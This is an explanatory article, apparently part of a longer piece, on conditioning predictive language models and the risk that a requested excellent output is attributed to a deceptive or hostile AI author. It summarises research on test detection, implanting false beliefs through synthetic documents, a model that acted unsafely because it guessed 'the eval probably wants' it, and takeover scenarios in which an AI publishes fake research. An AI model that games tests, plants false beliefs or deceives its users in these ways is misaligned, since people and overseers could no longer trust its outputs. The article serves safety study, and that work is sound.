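| Shape of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.957 |
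| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.926 |
| Drug properties | 0.605 | 0.633 |

DDOM beat its training data on every task when asked for the best score in that data. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues chose this target because results improved up to about that score and then tapered off. They confirmed this on a simple mathematical function after removing the top 10% of the examples. The model still found points better than any it had seen, but it did best when asked for the highest remaining score.

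Picking the best of 256 designs is also eight bits of selection, and the table does not show how good a typical design was. Methods that search directly for high-scoring designs were also allowed 256 designs and often did about as well. DDOM had the best average rank of the eight methods, but one of the others had a higher average score, though its results were much less consistent.

*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) describes a conflict between training, which teaches the model to produce designs like those in the data, and the search for a higher score, which pushes it away from them. A later method, Diff-BBO, trains several models and uses their estimated uncertainty to decide what score to request. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) argues that this takes a lot of computing and that the uncertainty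 is hard to estimate for complicated designs. So the model can go somewhat beyond the best example, but it gives no reliable sign of how far.

### Chess models that beat their players

A model can also outperform its training data without being asked for a high score. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, each only on games between players below a certain rating. The data included moves and results but not ratings, so nobody could ask a model to play like a strong player.

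The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature near zero, where a model nearly always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. They did not surpass those players at a temperature of 1, where a model plays each move about as often as the players would.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference as a majority vote. A model that imitates a group of players exactly is an average of them, so it cannot beat the best member when all of them face the same positions. But if the players make different mistakes, the most common move in a position may be better than the move any one of them would reliably choose. Lowering the temperature selects that move. This raised the weakest model's average chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of the gain came from a few positions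 where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. They found that players in this group agreed more often on their moves, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters make.

This kind of averaging could make some very rare outputs typical. Suppose a proof has 77 steps and mathematicians get each one right 70% of the time. A sampled proof is correct about one time in a trillion. But the correct step is the most common one each time, so a model at zero temperature writes the whole proof on the first attempt. The distribution still moves by about 40 bits, but nobody has to search through outputs or score them. If the unwritten proof were rare for this reason, the objection from rare outcomes would fail.

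### Averaging out errors and finding new ideas

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They tested these with simulated experts who write about a fictional world, so that the model could not have learned the facts beforehand.

The first is the majority vote, which they call skill denoising. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

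Skill selection works when experts know different subjects and write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates whoever usually discusses a question can be good at both law and cryptography. This can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they write about the subject less often than the experts do.

With skill generalization, the model combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which country that town is in, the model may be able to name the country although neither expert could. This resembles the stitching that return conditioning generally cannot do. Abreu and colleagues argue that it is possible if the model learns the facts in a reusable form, which is simpler than memorizing every combination. Skill generalization is the most promising of the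 three for the mathematician, since a proof may need only a lemma from one field and a technique from another.

In all three cases, at least one expert already knows each piece of the answer. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors from chess moves is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Averaging can even make such solutions harder to find. Suppose that 76 steps of the proof are routine but the last depends on an idea that occurs to one mathematician in a million. A model at zero temperature gets the routine steps right and then always chooses the more common, wrong step. Ordinary sampling would find the right one once in a million attempts at that step, but a person or a program would then have to recognize that it works.

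## When the model explains the condition away

A condition works only if the model interprets it as the user intended. But the mathematician's journal heading could appear on a page without a correct proof. The page could come from a novel or a parody, its author could be mistaken, the date could be wrong, or someone could have written it to test how a language model would respond. If a genuine proof is very unlikely, one of these may be the better explanation. The model then explains the condition away, which means it accounts for the page in a way the user didn't intend and continues the page accordingly.

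### What a page can establish

A model can explain a condition away because a prompt supplies only an observation conditional. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a security camera pointed at a diamond. Someone with a model of the camera's pictures can condition it on the camera showing the diamond tomorrow, but not on the diamond still being there. A thief might have taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that collects and filters its training text. A user can condition the model on a page about a proof, but not on the proof being correct.

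The model's explanation of a page depends on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model conditioned on the observation that Evan Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family. If the model also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there has been an earthquake. A stronger model can therefore explain the same page differently, but its explanation isn't necessarily closer to what the user wanted.

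Each explanation of the journal page leads to a different continuation. If the page comes from a novel, the characters probably celebrate the proof, but the text doesn't include it. If the author is overclaiming, the page continues with a full-length argument that has a gap in it. If the date is wrong, the paper contains only what mathematicians know today. If the page is a prompt, the model might predict how a person would extend the prompt, as Hubinger and colleagues warn. That could mean another endorsement and no mathematics.

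### The odds of a genuine solution

Suppose that, of all the pages about the conjecture that the model might encounter, one in a billion contains a genuine solution, one in 10,000 is a paper that wrongly claims one, and one in 1,000 is a prompt written by a tester. For simplicity, suppose also that all these pages open with the journal heading and no others do. A page with that heading then has about a 91% chance of being a tester's prompt, a 9% chance of being a mistaken paper, and a one in 1.1 million chance of containing a genuine solution.

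The mathematician now adds two observations, perhaps a report that a second team has checked the argument and a log in which a proof-checking program accepts it. Suppose that they are independent, and that each is 1,000 times as likely if the solution is genuine as if the author is overclaiming. The odds of a genuine solution against an overclaimed one are then

(10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴) × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10.

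A genuine solution is now ten times as likely as an overclaimed one. With only one of the two observations, an overclaimed solution would still be 100 times as likely as a genuine one.

The observations don't help rule out the tester, who can type a report and a log as easily as a heading. If testers include them as often as they would accompany a genuine solution, a tester remains a million times as likely as a genuine solution. The two observations together then raise the chance of a genuine solution from one in 1.1 million to one in a million.

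Some testers might not go to that much trouble. If only one in 100 would write both observations, the odds in the tester's favor fall to 10,000 to one. But people who write prompts have a motive to include many endorsements, and few real journal pages have so many. Past some point, more evidence of this kind could make it more likely that a tester wrote the page.

The figure for testers is invented, and a model trained only on text from before chatbots would have little reason to suspect that a tester wrote the page. But Hubinger and colleagues think the training data of later models very likely include prompts and the outputs they produced. The mathematician did write the page to get a response from a model, so a better predictor should be more confident in that explanation. Only an observation that the mathematician could not have written would be strong evidence against it.

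### More observations, trusted labels and filters

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, and the simplest is to add observations to the condition. Their example is a page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious book or an April Fools' Day post on the forum LessWrong. They suggest conditioning on the page being online on several days, on it not having appeared on April 1, on technical analyses and news reports from reliable sources, and on cryptographically signed statements by researchers who agree with the book.

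This works against parody, because few people write a serious technical analysis of a joke. Hubinger and colleagues expect that enough observations will eventually solve the problem of fiction. It also works against overclaiming, as in the example above, but only if the observations are independent. If the second team relied on the journal's referees, its report might be only ten times as likely if the solution were genuine as if it were overclaimed. An overclaimed solution would then still be ten times as likely as a genuine one.

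The signed statements are the only item on the list that a tester could not simply type. A valid signature requires the signer's private key, so a model able to check signatures would recognize a fake. But the mathematician does not have the keys either, and would have to persuade real specialists to sign a false statement.

Trusted date and source labels narrow down where a page came from. The address of the journal's own website rules out a parody on another site, and the date label rules out a wrong date on the page. Labels help less with overclaiming, because good journals sometimes publish mistaken proofs. Hubinger and colleagues think labels help rule out the tester only if the model has learned to predict its training data and nothing else. If the model also assigns some probability to the text being a prompt, it can infer that a tester typed the label too.

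The most direct remedy for the tester is a filter. Developers would train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell real documents from prompts, and would use only the conditions it accepts as real. They would leave out anything that nobody can fake yet, such as a complete camera image from the future, and let the main model fill it in. The discriminator has to be as good at recognizing prompts as the main model, or the main model will recognize some that the discriminator let through. The filter also doesn't help against fiction and overclaiming, because novels and mistaken papers are real documents.

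Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any method can reliably keep a model from knowing that it is reading a prompt. One reason is that some facts are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. If someone finds the primes in the future, a page written after that could include them, and a single multiplication would confirm them. Nobody can write that page today, and a prompt that leaves out exactly the details that are hardest to fake also gives the model a clue that it is reading a prompt.

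Models are also getting better at a similar task, telling tests of AI systems from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions drawn from both. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Recognizing a test is a different task from recognizing an invented journal page, but a discriminator would have to keep up with the same trend.

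An invented condition can also contain contradictions. If a video contains small violations of the laws of physics, a model may treat it as part of an animated film. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning instead on a report about the evidence, such as a discriminator's finding that an image contains a dog, without supplying the image. The mathematician could condition on a proof checker having accepted a file, without writing any of its contents. This avoids mistakes in the details, but a tester could also write such a report.

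### True events that models called fake

Recent chatbots have explained away conditions that were true. On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. That morning, the magazine *Wired* asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, about the capture (quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*). ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened, while Claude and Gemini did not. ChatGPT also suggested causes for the "confusion", including sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

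ChatGPT and Perplexity treated an accurate question as if its author were misinformed. Perplexity's answer attributed claims like those in the question to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Two days later, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the article attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Without a search, the model had only the question and training data that ended in September 2024.

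A case from November 2025 is closer to the tester in the odds example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025 by showing it news articles and images. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, in The Hans India, reports that the model responded that they were fabricated and kept generating reasons why Karpathy must be trying to trick it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection and accepted the date once it had access to current information. Adding more articles did little because they all came from Karpathy, the person under suspicion, while the search results came from a source he did not control.

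In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that an earlier model's reasoning attributed correct dates in 2025 to a fault in the computer's clock. When the user asked about this, the model's reply included an apology and then placed April 3, 2025, about a year in the future.

The improbability of later events does not fully explain these mistakes. Companies nearly always release a model after its training data end, so a model that predicted its own circumstances well would expect dates later than any it had seen. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces much of the behavior to the examples used in post-training. The researchers gave models 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026 and measured how often the models expressed doubt that it was 2026. They then trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another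 developer's training set. The trained model doubted the date when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but not when it learned from the other developer's original answers to the same prompts.

In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to these prompts with the other developer's answers removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The model apparently picks up the habit from the rest of the Gemini answers unless other examples teach it something different. So a model may reject a true date because it has learned to imitate a doubtful assistant, without weighing the evidence. A commenter under Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found that Google's open Gemma models didn't doubt dates much more than Qwen, a Chinese model, so the habit is not unique to Gemini.

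### Answering as if the condition held

Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about a model that identifies its input as a prompt but responds as if the condition were true. Such a model would write what its training data would most likely contain if the page really existed. They find this quite plausible but are uncertain, because it depends on which way of generalizing is more natural for the model. Companies have a strong reason to make it work, since a model that only predicted longer prompts would be nearly useless. Even such a model could correctly predict that the page would appear in a collection of prompts, because the training text may include such collections. Developers could remove them, or users could add a condition that rules them out.

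Gemini 3 has sometimes behaved much as Hubinger and colleagues hoped. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning about several current events. The model took news about the US government for satire or an alternate reality, and described search results about the vice president as "almost certainly simulated". It treated the current date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. Yet it planned to answer as if the search results described current reality, and according to the post, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

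Those questions required only repeating what the search results contained. A model can accept a date in this way without it affecting the rest of what the model writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that, across 351 years, telling a model the year changed the year it stated 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses only 1.7% of the time. A model could therefore accept that a journal page is from 2050 and still write as if it were the year the model usually assumes.

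A model that suspects a test may also try to work out what the tester wants. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, both in single replies and while they controlled a simulated robot. Where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of the single-reply cases and 6% of the robot-control cases. Most of these cases involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behavior in a simulated test, but continued, "the eval probably wants the pour done". It then poured the liquid as instructed, partly because of its guess about the tester. A model that reasoned this way about the unwritten proof might aim for whatever would satisfy the mathematician, which could be a convincing argument with a hidden gap.

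Suspicion may change results in other cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. This is only a correlation, and suspicion may not be the cause, since some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. The paper concludes that suspicion does not seem to influence outcomes systematically.

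### Implanting the belief

Developers can train a model to believe a false claim instead of telling it in a prompt that the claim is true. They generate thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, then train the model further on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. They counted a belief as deep if the model applied it in related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

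To test prompting, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. The prompted model often applied the claim in practical tasks and in reasoning about its consequences. But it often abandoned the claim when told to scrutinize its beliefs or when a second model argued with it. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim produced beliefs that mostly survived both challenges. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

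The mathematician cares only about the proof, so a shallow belief might be enough. If a prompted model writes a correct proof while pretending that referees have approved it, the pretence does no harm. But finding a proof requires checking every step, and a model that examines its assumptions closely is more likely to notice that nobody has shown that a proof exists.

Plausibility strongly affects which beliefs training can implant. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model assigned to each false claim when choosing between it and the true version. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the claims. The model readily came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, but its belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse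 cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

If a model weighs explanations by how likely they are, its belief in a claim should depend on both the claim's plausibility and its source. The results fit the prediction about source less well. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the changes made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Stating a claim directly and consistently mattered much more. The model was trained on the documents, not prompted with them, so a respected name in a prompt could still have an effect. But the result casts some doubt on the idea that models discount claims from unreliable authors.

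Implanting a belief this way takes a new round of training for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document. They then tested it on claims it had not seen, and counted a response as belief only if it relied on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. The original model met this standard in only 9% of responses to simple questions, because it almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a claim. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

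This comes close to training a model to respond as if a condition were true. Sutradhar and Roger also checked a readout of the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but hardly at all after training. Beliefs from the tag were less stable than beliefs trained separately for each claim, and the model gave them up more often when a user objected. Further training that rewarded the model for relying on the claim without mentioning the prompt raised scores on some tests, but the model may only have learned to avoid mentioning the source.

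The tag worked less well for claims about events after the model's training data ended. The model knew nothing about the events, so it attributed the claims to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on each claim separately, and such claims were among the easiest to implant because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. A new proof of the conjecture would be such an event, so the mathematician might do better to train the model on documents about the proof than to announce it in a prompt.

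But those documents could not contain the proof, since nobody has it. When Sutradhar and Roger's model used a false claim in its answers, it sometimes made up supporting details and authorities and called the true account outdated. A model that fully believes in the proof but cannot work it out might likewise make up the missing steps.

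## When the likeliest author is another AI

An AI could also have written a page containing an excellent proof. This explanation gets more likely as the requested output gets better, unlike the explanations that the page comes from a novel, a tester's prompt or a mistaken paper. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from an AI.

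When a model that predicts text well is asked for a better proof or research plan, it should assign more probability to an abler author. Once the ablest authors are AIs, it should therefore assign more probability to an AI author. The amount of AI text in the training data also matters, because it affects the probability the model assigns to an AI author before accounting for quality.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible example of this in text-davinci-002. Given only the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article about lost jobs and misuse, ending with a line that credited "an AI writer". When they asked for the author directly below the title, it gave the name Sophia. The article's style may have made an AI author more likely, or AI authors may be credited at the end of articles more often than human ones. The evidence is weak, since fine-tuning may have biased the model toward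 calling itself an AI, and the same prompt produced different text when they retried it later.

### Why the AI author might be misaligned

A mathematician who wants a proof would be well served by one from a competent and honest AI. The danger comes from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend. Suppose someone asks a model for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Researchers are very unlikely to find one that soon, but a deceptive AI could publish a convincing fake. A model that predicts well might therefore attribute the solution to a deceptive AI and write what that AI would have written.

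*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post that builds on the same ideas, suggests why an AI would publish false research. An AI that has taken over could expect people in other possible worlds to ask predictive models for research from a world like its own. Publishing false research would take very little effort, and readers who trusted a prediction of that research might build an AI that the first AI had designed. Hubinger and colleagues anticipate that this will seem far-fetched. They reply that a real solution within a year is also very improbable, so the model's prediction depends on how likely each explanation is relative to the other.

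The predicting model doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. It would be unwise to trust that researcher, even though they have only human abilities, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious threat. A weak model's imitation would still be less dangerous than a strong model's, because it would contain only deceptions the weak model could devise.

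A model can predict text by a hostile superintelligence even if its training data contain none, as long as it assigns some probability to such an AI existing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that conditioning on research too good for people to produce raises this probability, so they expect models to start predicting such text before any hostile superintelligence exists. That holds only if a hostile AI is more likely than people to produce the requested research, which is probably true when the problem is hard enough.

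Predicting future research is safe when hostile AI is unlikely, but then the world would probably have been fine anyway. As hostile AI becomes more likely, people need the predictions more, and the predictions become more dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning reduces the overall risk only if users can find conditions that avoid this problem.

### The floor on safe conditions

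A user can try to rule out hostile AI with further conditions, but there is a limit to how improbable those conditions can be. Let m be the probability that the model gives to an AI that already exists and would fake whatever the user asks to see. Let h be the probability that people would produce the same observation without such an AI. If the AI always succeeds in faking it, then

P(people produced it | observation) = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m] ≈ h / (h + m).

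The approximation holds when m is small. If m is 10⁻⁴ and h is 10⁻⁶, the probability of the human explanation is 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴), or about 1%, which leaves about 99% for the AI explanation.

When h equals m, the two explanations are equally likely, so half of the samples would come from the predicted manipulator. A condition is therefore safe only if h is well above m. In this example, keeping the manipulator's share below 1% requires h to be at least about one in 100.

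Adding endorsements does not help. In the earlier odds example, two independent checks made a genuine solution more likely than an overclaimed one. But an AI that can fake the proof's reception can fake the checks too, so each check lowers the probability of the human explanation without changing that of the AI explanation.

The probability h is the chance that people would ever produce the page, however rare such pages are. If there is a 60% chance that someone proves the conjecture by 2050, asking for that proof requires only an event with a 60% chance of happening, even if one paper in 500 contains it. The floor becomes a problem when people would probably never find the proof.

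The assumption that the AI can fake anything is extreme. Even an AI that guessed users would ask for a solution to alignment could hardly guess which 100-day weather record they would put in the prompt. If the AI would fake a particular observation only one time in 100, the floor falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the human explanation in the example rises from 1% to about 50%. On the other hand, Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI companies have built might be enough to make m itself high.

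*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* uses the same calculation to decide when to predict a plan's success instead of simply carrying out the plan. Let n be the probability that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI, and c the chance that the plan works in such a world. The post assumes that reading a manipulator's output is always fatal and that reading a genuine success always lets the user succeed. The chance of success from a prediction is then

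nc / (nc + 1 − n),

which is greater than c only if c is less than 2 − 1/n. For n = 0.9, prediction is better for any plan with less than an 89% chance of working. If n is below one half, it is always worse.

### The limited-bits argument

A related argument from 2022 is that imitating people can supply only a few bits of optimization. Suppose a powerful model assigns a probability of one in 32 to humanity handling advanced AI safely. Conditioning the model on that success takes five bits. The less likely success is, the more bits the condition has to supply, and the less likely the result is to resemble ordinary researchers doing good work.

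Hostile AI is one reason. The table shows how the floor affects increasingly strong conditions, again with a one in 10,000 chance that a manipulative AI already exists and would fake the result.

| Bits needed | Chance that people succeed | Share of the human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 91% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 23% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.9% |

The argument also applies when no AI is involved. At 20 bits, humanity has about a one in a million chance, and many strange events are at least that likely. If the user specifies only that AI does not take over, the model may describe a world where a nuclear war, an asteroid or even aliens prevented it. Some of these worlds are less dangerous to read about than one run by a hostile AI, but hardly any contain researchers working undisturbed for decades. The user would have to specify the desired world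 in much more detail.

Another part of the argument is that a prompt may be unable to specify such a world at all. Every document in the training data comes from our world. If AI is going to take over here, the data contain no writing from a world where it isn't, so a page describing a safe world is most likely fiction written in ours. One reply was that novels, histories and mistaken texts already describe other worlds, and that better prompts could make a model write from inside them. But the people who write such texts, like those who write stories dated 2050, have only present-day knowledge.

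Another reply was that a one-in-a-million chance is far too pessimistic, but the calculation depends on the model's estimate, not people's. A model able to predict decades of research might put the probability of an AI takeover close to zero or one, even if people are uncertain. This could help or hurt, depending on which outcome the model predicts.

A third commenter pointed out that a powerful model's predictions would change the future. The commenter argued that if reading them doubled the chance of success, success would be the only self-consistent prediction, but certain failure is also self-consistent, because twice zero is zero. Hubinger and colleagues treat this kind of feedback as a danger, since a model that accounts for its own influence might favour predictions that make the world easier to predict.

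The most practical reply was to condition on something less improbable, such as thousands of today's researchers generating and criticizing ideas in parallel, none of whom would need to make a great breakthrough. According to the argument itself, imitating human researchers is also the best of the simple approaches to alignment, and the recommended one for anyone who suddenly has a very capable model and no better plan.

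### Proposed escapes

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on worlds where powerful AI is less likely. The prompt could include reports that a disaster has destroyed chip factories, that computing has become much more expensive, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back but left some alignment researchers alive. Research predicted for such a world can be useful even if the world itself is undesirable.

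Whether this helps depends on how probable the disaster is. Suppose the model assigns a 20% chance to a hostile AI taking over before the requested research is finished, but only 1% if there has been a war. Suppose it also assigns a one in 10,000 chance to an existing AI having faked news of the war. If a real war has a probability of one in 100, conditioning on the news raises the chance that it was faked to about 1%, and the total risk falls from 20% to about 2%. If a real war has a probability of only one in 10,000, a faked war is as likely as a real one, and the total risk rises to about 50%. The probability that matters is again the model's own, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to be harder to find out for an altered present than for the future.

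Training only on older text lowers the minimum probability the model gives to a hostile AI author, because such an AI was less likely to exist when the text was written. A model like talkie, with its 1930 cutoff, should give this almost no probability. But there is much less old text, and talkie is weak as a result. Hubinger and colleagues suggest assembling large datasets now for use years later.

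They also consider training a model on everything and then asking it about an altered past. But if the prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 and the training text runs to 2022, that text contains plenty of evidence against the war. The model may treat the description as fiction or as the work of a manipulative AI. A discussion of the forum post *conditioning generative models with restrictions* raises the similar problem that, if a prompt places future research in the past, a malicious AI could become the most likely explanation for how it got there.

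Parallel short predictions are more promising in theory. In the earlier example, if people have a one in a million chance of producing a complete solution, a request for the whole solution gets a human author 1% of the time. If the solution instead has two independent halves, and people have a one in 1,000 chance of producing each, then each half has about a 91% chance of a human author, and both do about 83% of the time. With three independent parts at one in 100 each, all three have human authors 97% of the time.

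*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* confirms that splitting helps when a plan is very unlikely to work, although a single prediction is better for some plans with a moderate chance of working. But research rarely divides into independent parts. Users can't simply feed the result of one prediction into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than a year of research that takes a year. More predictions also mean more chances to sample a hostile AI. If each prediction carries an independent 1% risk, an average of one in 100 will sample one. Hubinger and colleagues note that the risk does not build up this way if the model is certain whether hostile AIs exist and only its users are unsure.

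Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, since any AI text it missed would be evidence that some authors are AIs. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

Another option is to accept an AI author and make a trustworthy one more likely, for example by conditioning on companies having adopted a safer way to build AI. But this requires knowing what the safer way is, and anyone who knows that could use it directly. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see this option mainly as a backup.

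The mathematician can deal with this problem more easily by using a proof-checking program, whose result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Even a hostile AI's proof is usable if it is correct. Hubinger and colleagues think such checks are unlikely to solve the general problem, because people can't formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI, the checking program may have flaws, and a human reader can still be manipulated by whatever accompanies the proof. The last two risks seem manageable for someone who wants only a proof and doesn't read the commentary. They are much harder to avoid with a plan for aligning AI, which people must read and act on for it to be useful.

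### The capable-human-group ceiling

The remaining option is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues advise against requesting anything beyond the model's ability, because an excessive request makes an AI author more likely without improving the output. They therefore suggest trying increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping when performance levels off.

They think even careful conditioning has a limit. They hope it can safely reach what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Asking for work that no conceivable group of people could produce practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. The mathematician's request is within the limit if such a group could prove the conjecture in five years, but a more elaborate heading will not help if no group of people could.

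The ceiling is much higher than what one typical expert can do, and Hubinger and colleagues hope it is high enough for the work of aligning the next, stronger models. In 2023, they called conditioning the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities from large language models, partly because training a model only to predict seemed less likely than other kinds of training to give it hidden goals.

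Critics doubted that this comparison was useful in practice. If careful conditioning gets less out of a model than ordinary post-training does, developers have to wait for a larger model to get the same help with safety research, and the larger model may be more dangerous. One defender answered that companies will build the larger models anyway, so someone needs to understand the risks of those models' predictions. It is also hard to know what a prompt makes a model predict, and a user who tries prompts until the output looks good is again optimizing for appearances.

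A model that predicts only people is also awkward as a product, because it will claim to be human when asked whether it is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting people who are pretending to be AIs, or using a second model to rewrite the answers, but they acknowledge that the strange conditions this requires could make an AI author more likely. Companies have since chosen instead to train assistants that identify themselves as AIs.

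### AI authors in 2026

Both premises of the argument are much stronger than they were in 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of more than five million webpages, that almost a quarter of pages had some AI-written text by August 2026, up from hardly any before 2022. Mathematics is now a more natural example than chess, because AI does original work in it and is a very plausible author for a new proof dated 2026.

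AI text is most common on the web pages that are least central in the network of links, and much rarer on government and university sites. A model trained on these pages might therefore associate AI writing with obscure websites more than with brilliant research. A trusted label with a university address would still make a human author more likely. Filtering out AI text looks harder, however. The study combined several AI detectors and corrected statistically for their errors, which works for estimating the total amount of AI text but can't identify every AI-written page.

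Capable, honest AIs also make a hostile author less likely. In the floor example, only people and a manipulator could have produced the observation. If an ordinary AI would also produce it honestly with probability one in 100, the manipulator's share falls from 99% to about 1%. The human share falls too, to about one in 10,000, but that doesn't matter to the mathematician. An excellent result therefore becomes less suspicious as ordinary AI systems become more capable, but only if those systems are trustworthy. So the alignment of existing AI matters more than whether the predicted author is human.

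The most likely AI author may even be the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that almost any continuation is then a valid prediction, because the model writes whatever it predicts it will write. They expect companies to fix this for commercial reasons, since such a model would be useless.

In late 2025, Evan Hubinger restated the chess argument for AI assistants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The essay describes four characters a model could play. Two are AIs less capable than humans, one aligned and one misaligned, modelled on fiction. The other two are superintelligent AIs, also one aligned and one misaligned, modelled on the model's prediction of how real ones would behave. Reinforcement learning on a weak model favours the fictional characters, because the model imitates superintelligence badly. As models improve, the same training starts to favour the superintelligent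 characters, and a misaligned one might hide its aims much better than a fictional one.

In the essay, Hubinger is more optimistic about prediction itself, lowering the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by pre-training alone from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict had continued to behave like predictors as they grew. Hubinger also recommends using AI models as automated alignment researchers while people keep working on the hardest problems.

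### How text about AI shapes AI behaviour

If an assistant's behaviour depends on what its model predicts an AI would do, stories and articles about AI should affect that behaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an assistant as a character that the model learned to simulate in pre-training and that post-training refined. In one example, they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and left the goal blank. The model filled the blank with making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. They recommend adding better AI role models to the training data, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

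Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

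| Training text | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they worked better than removing discussion of AI. The effect also survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on aligned examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on misaligned examples was also better than the ordinary model after post-training, which simple imitation would not explain.

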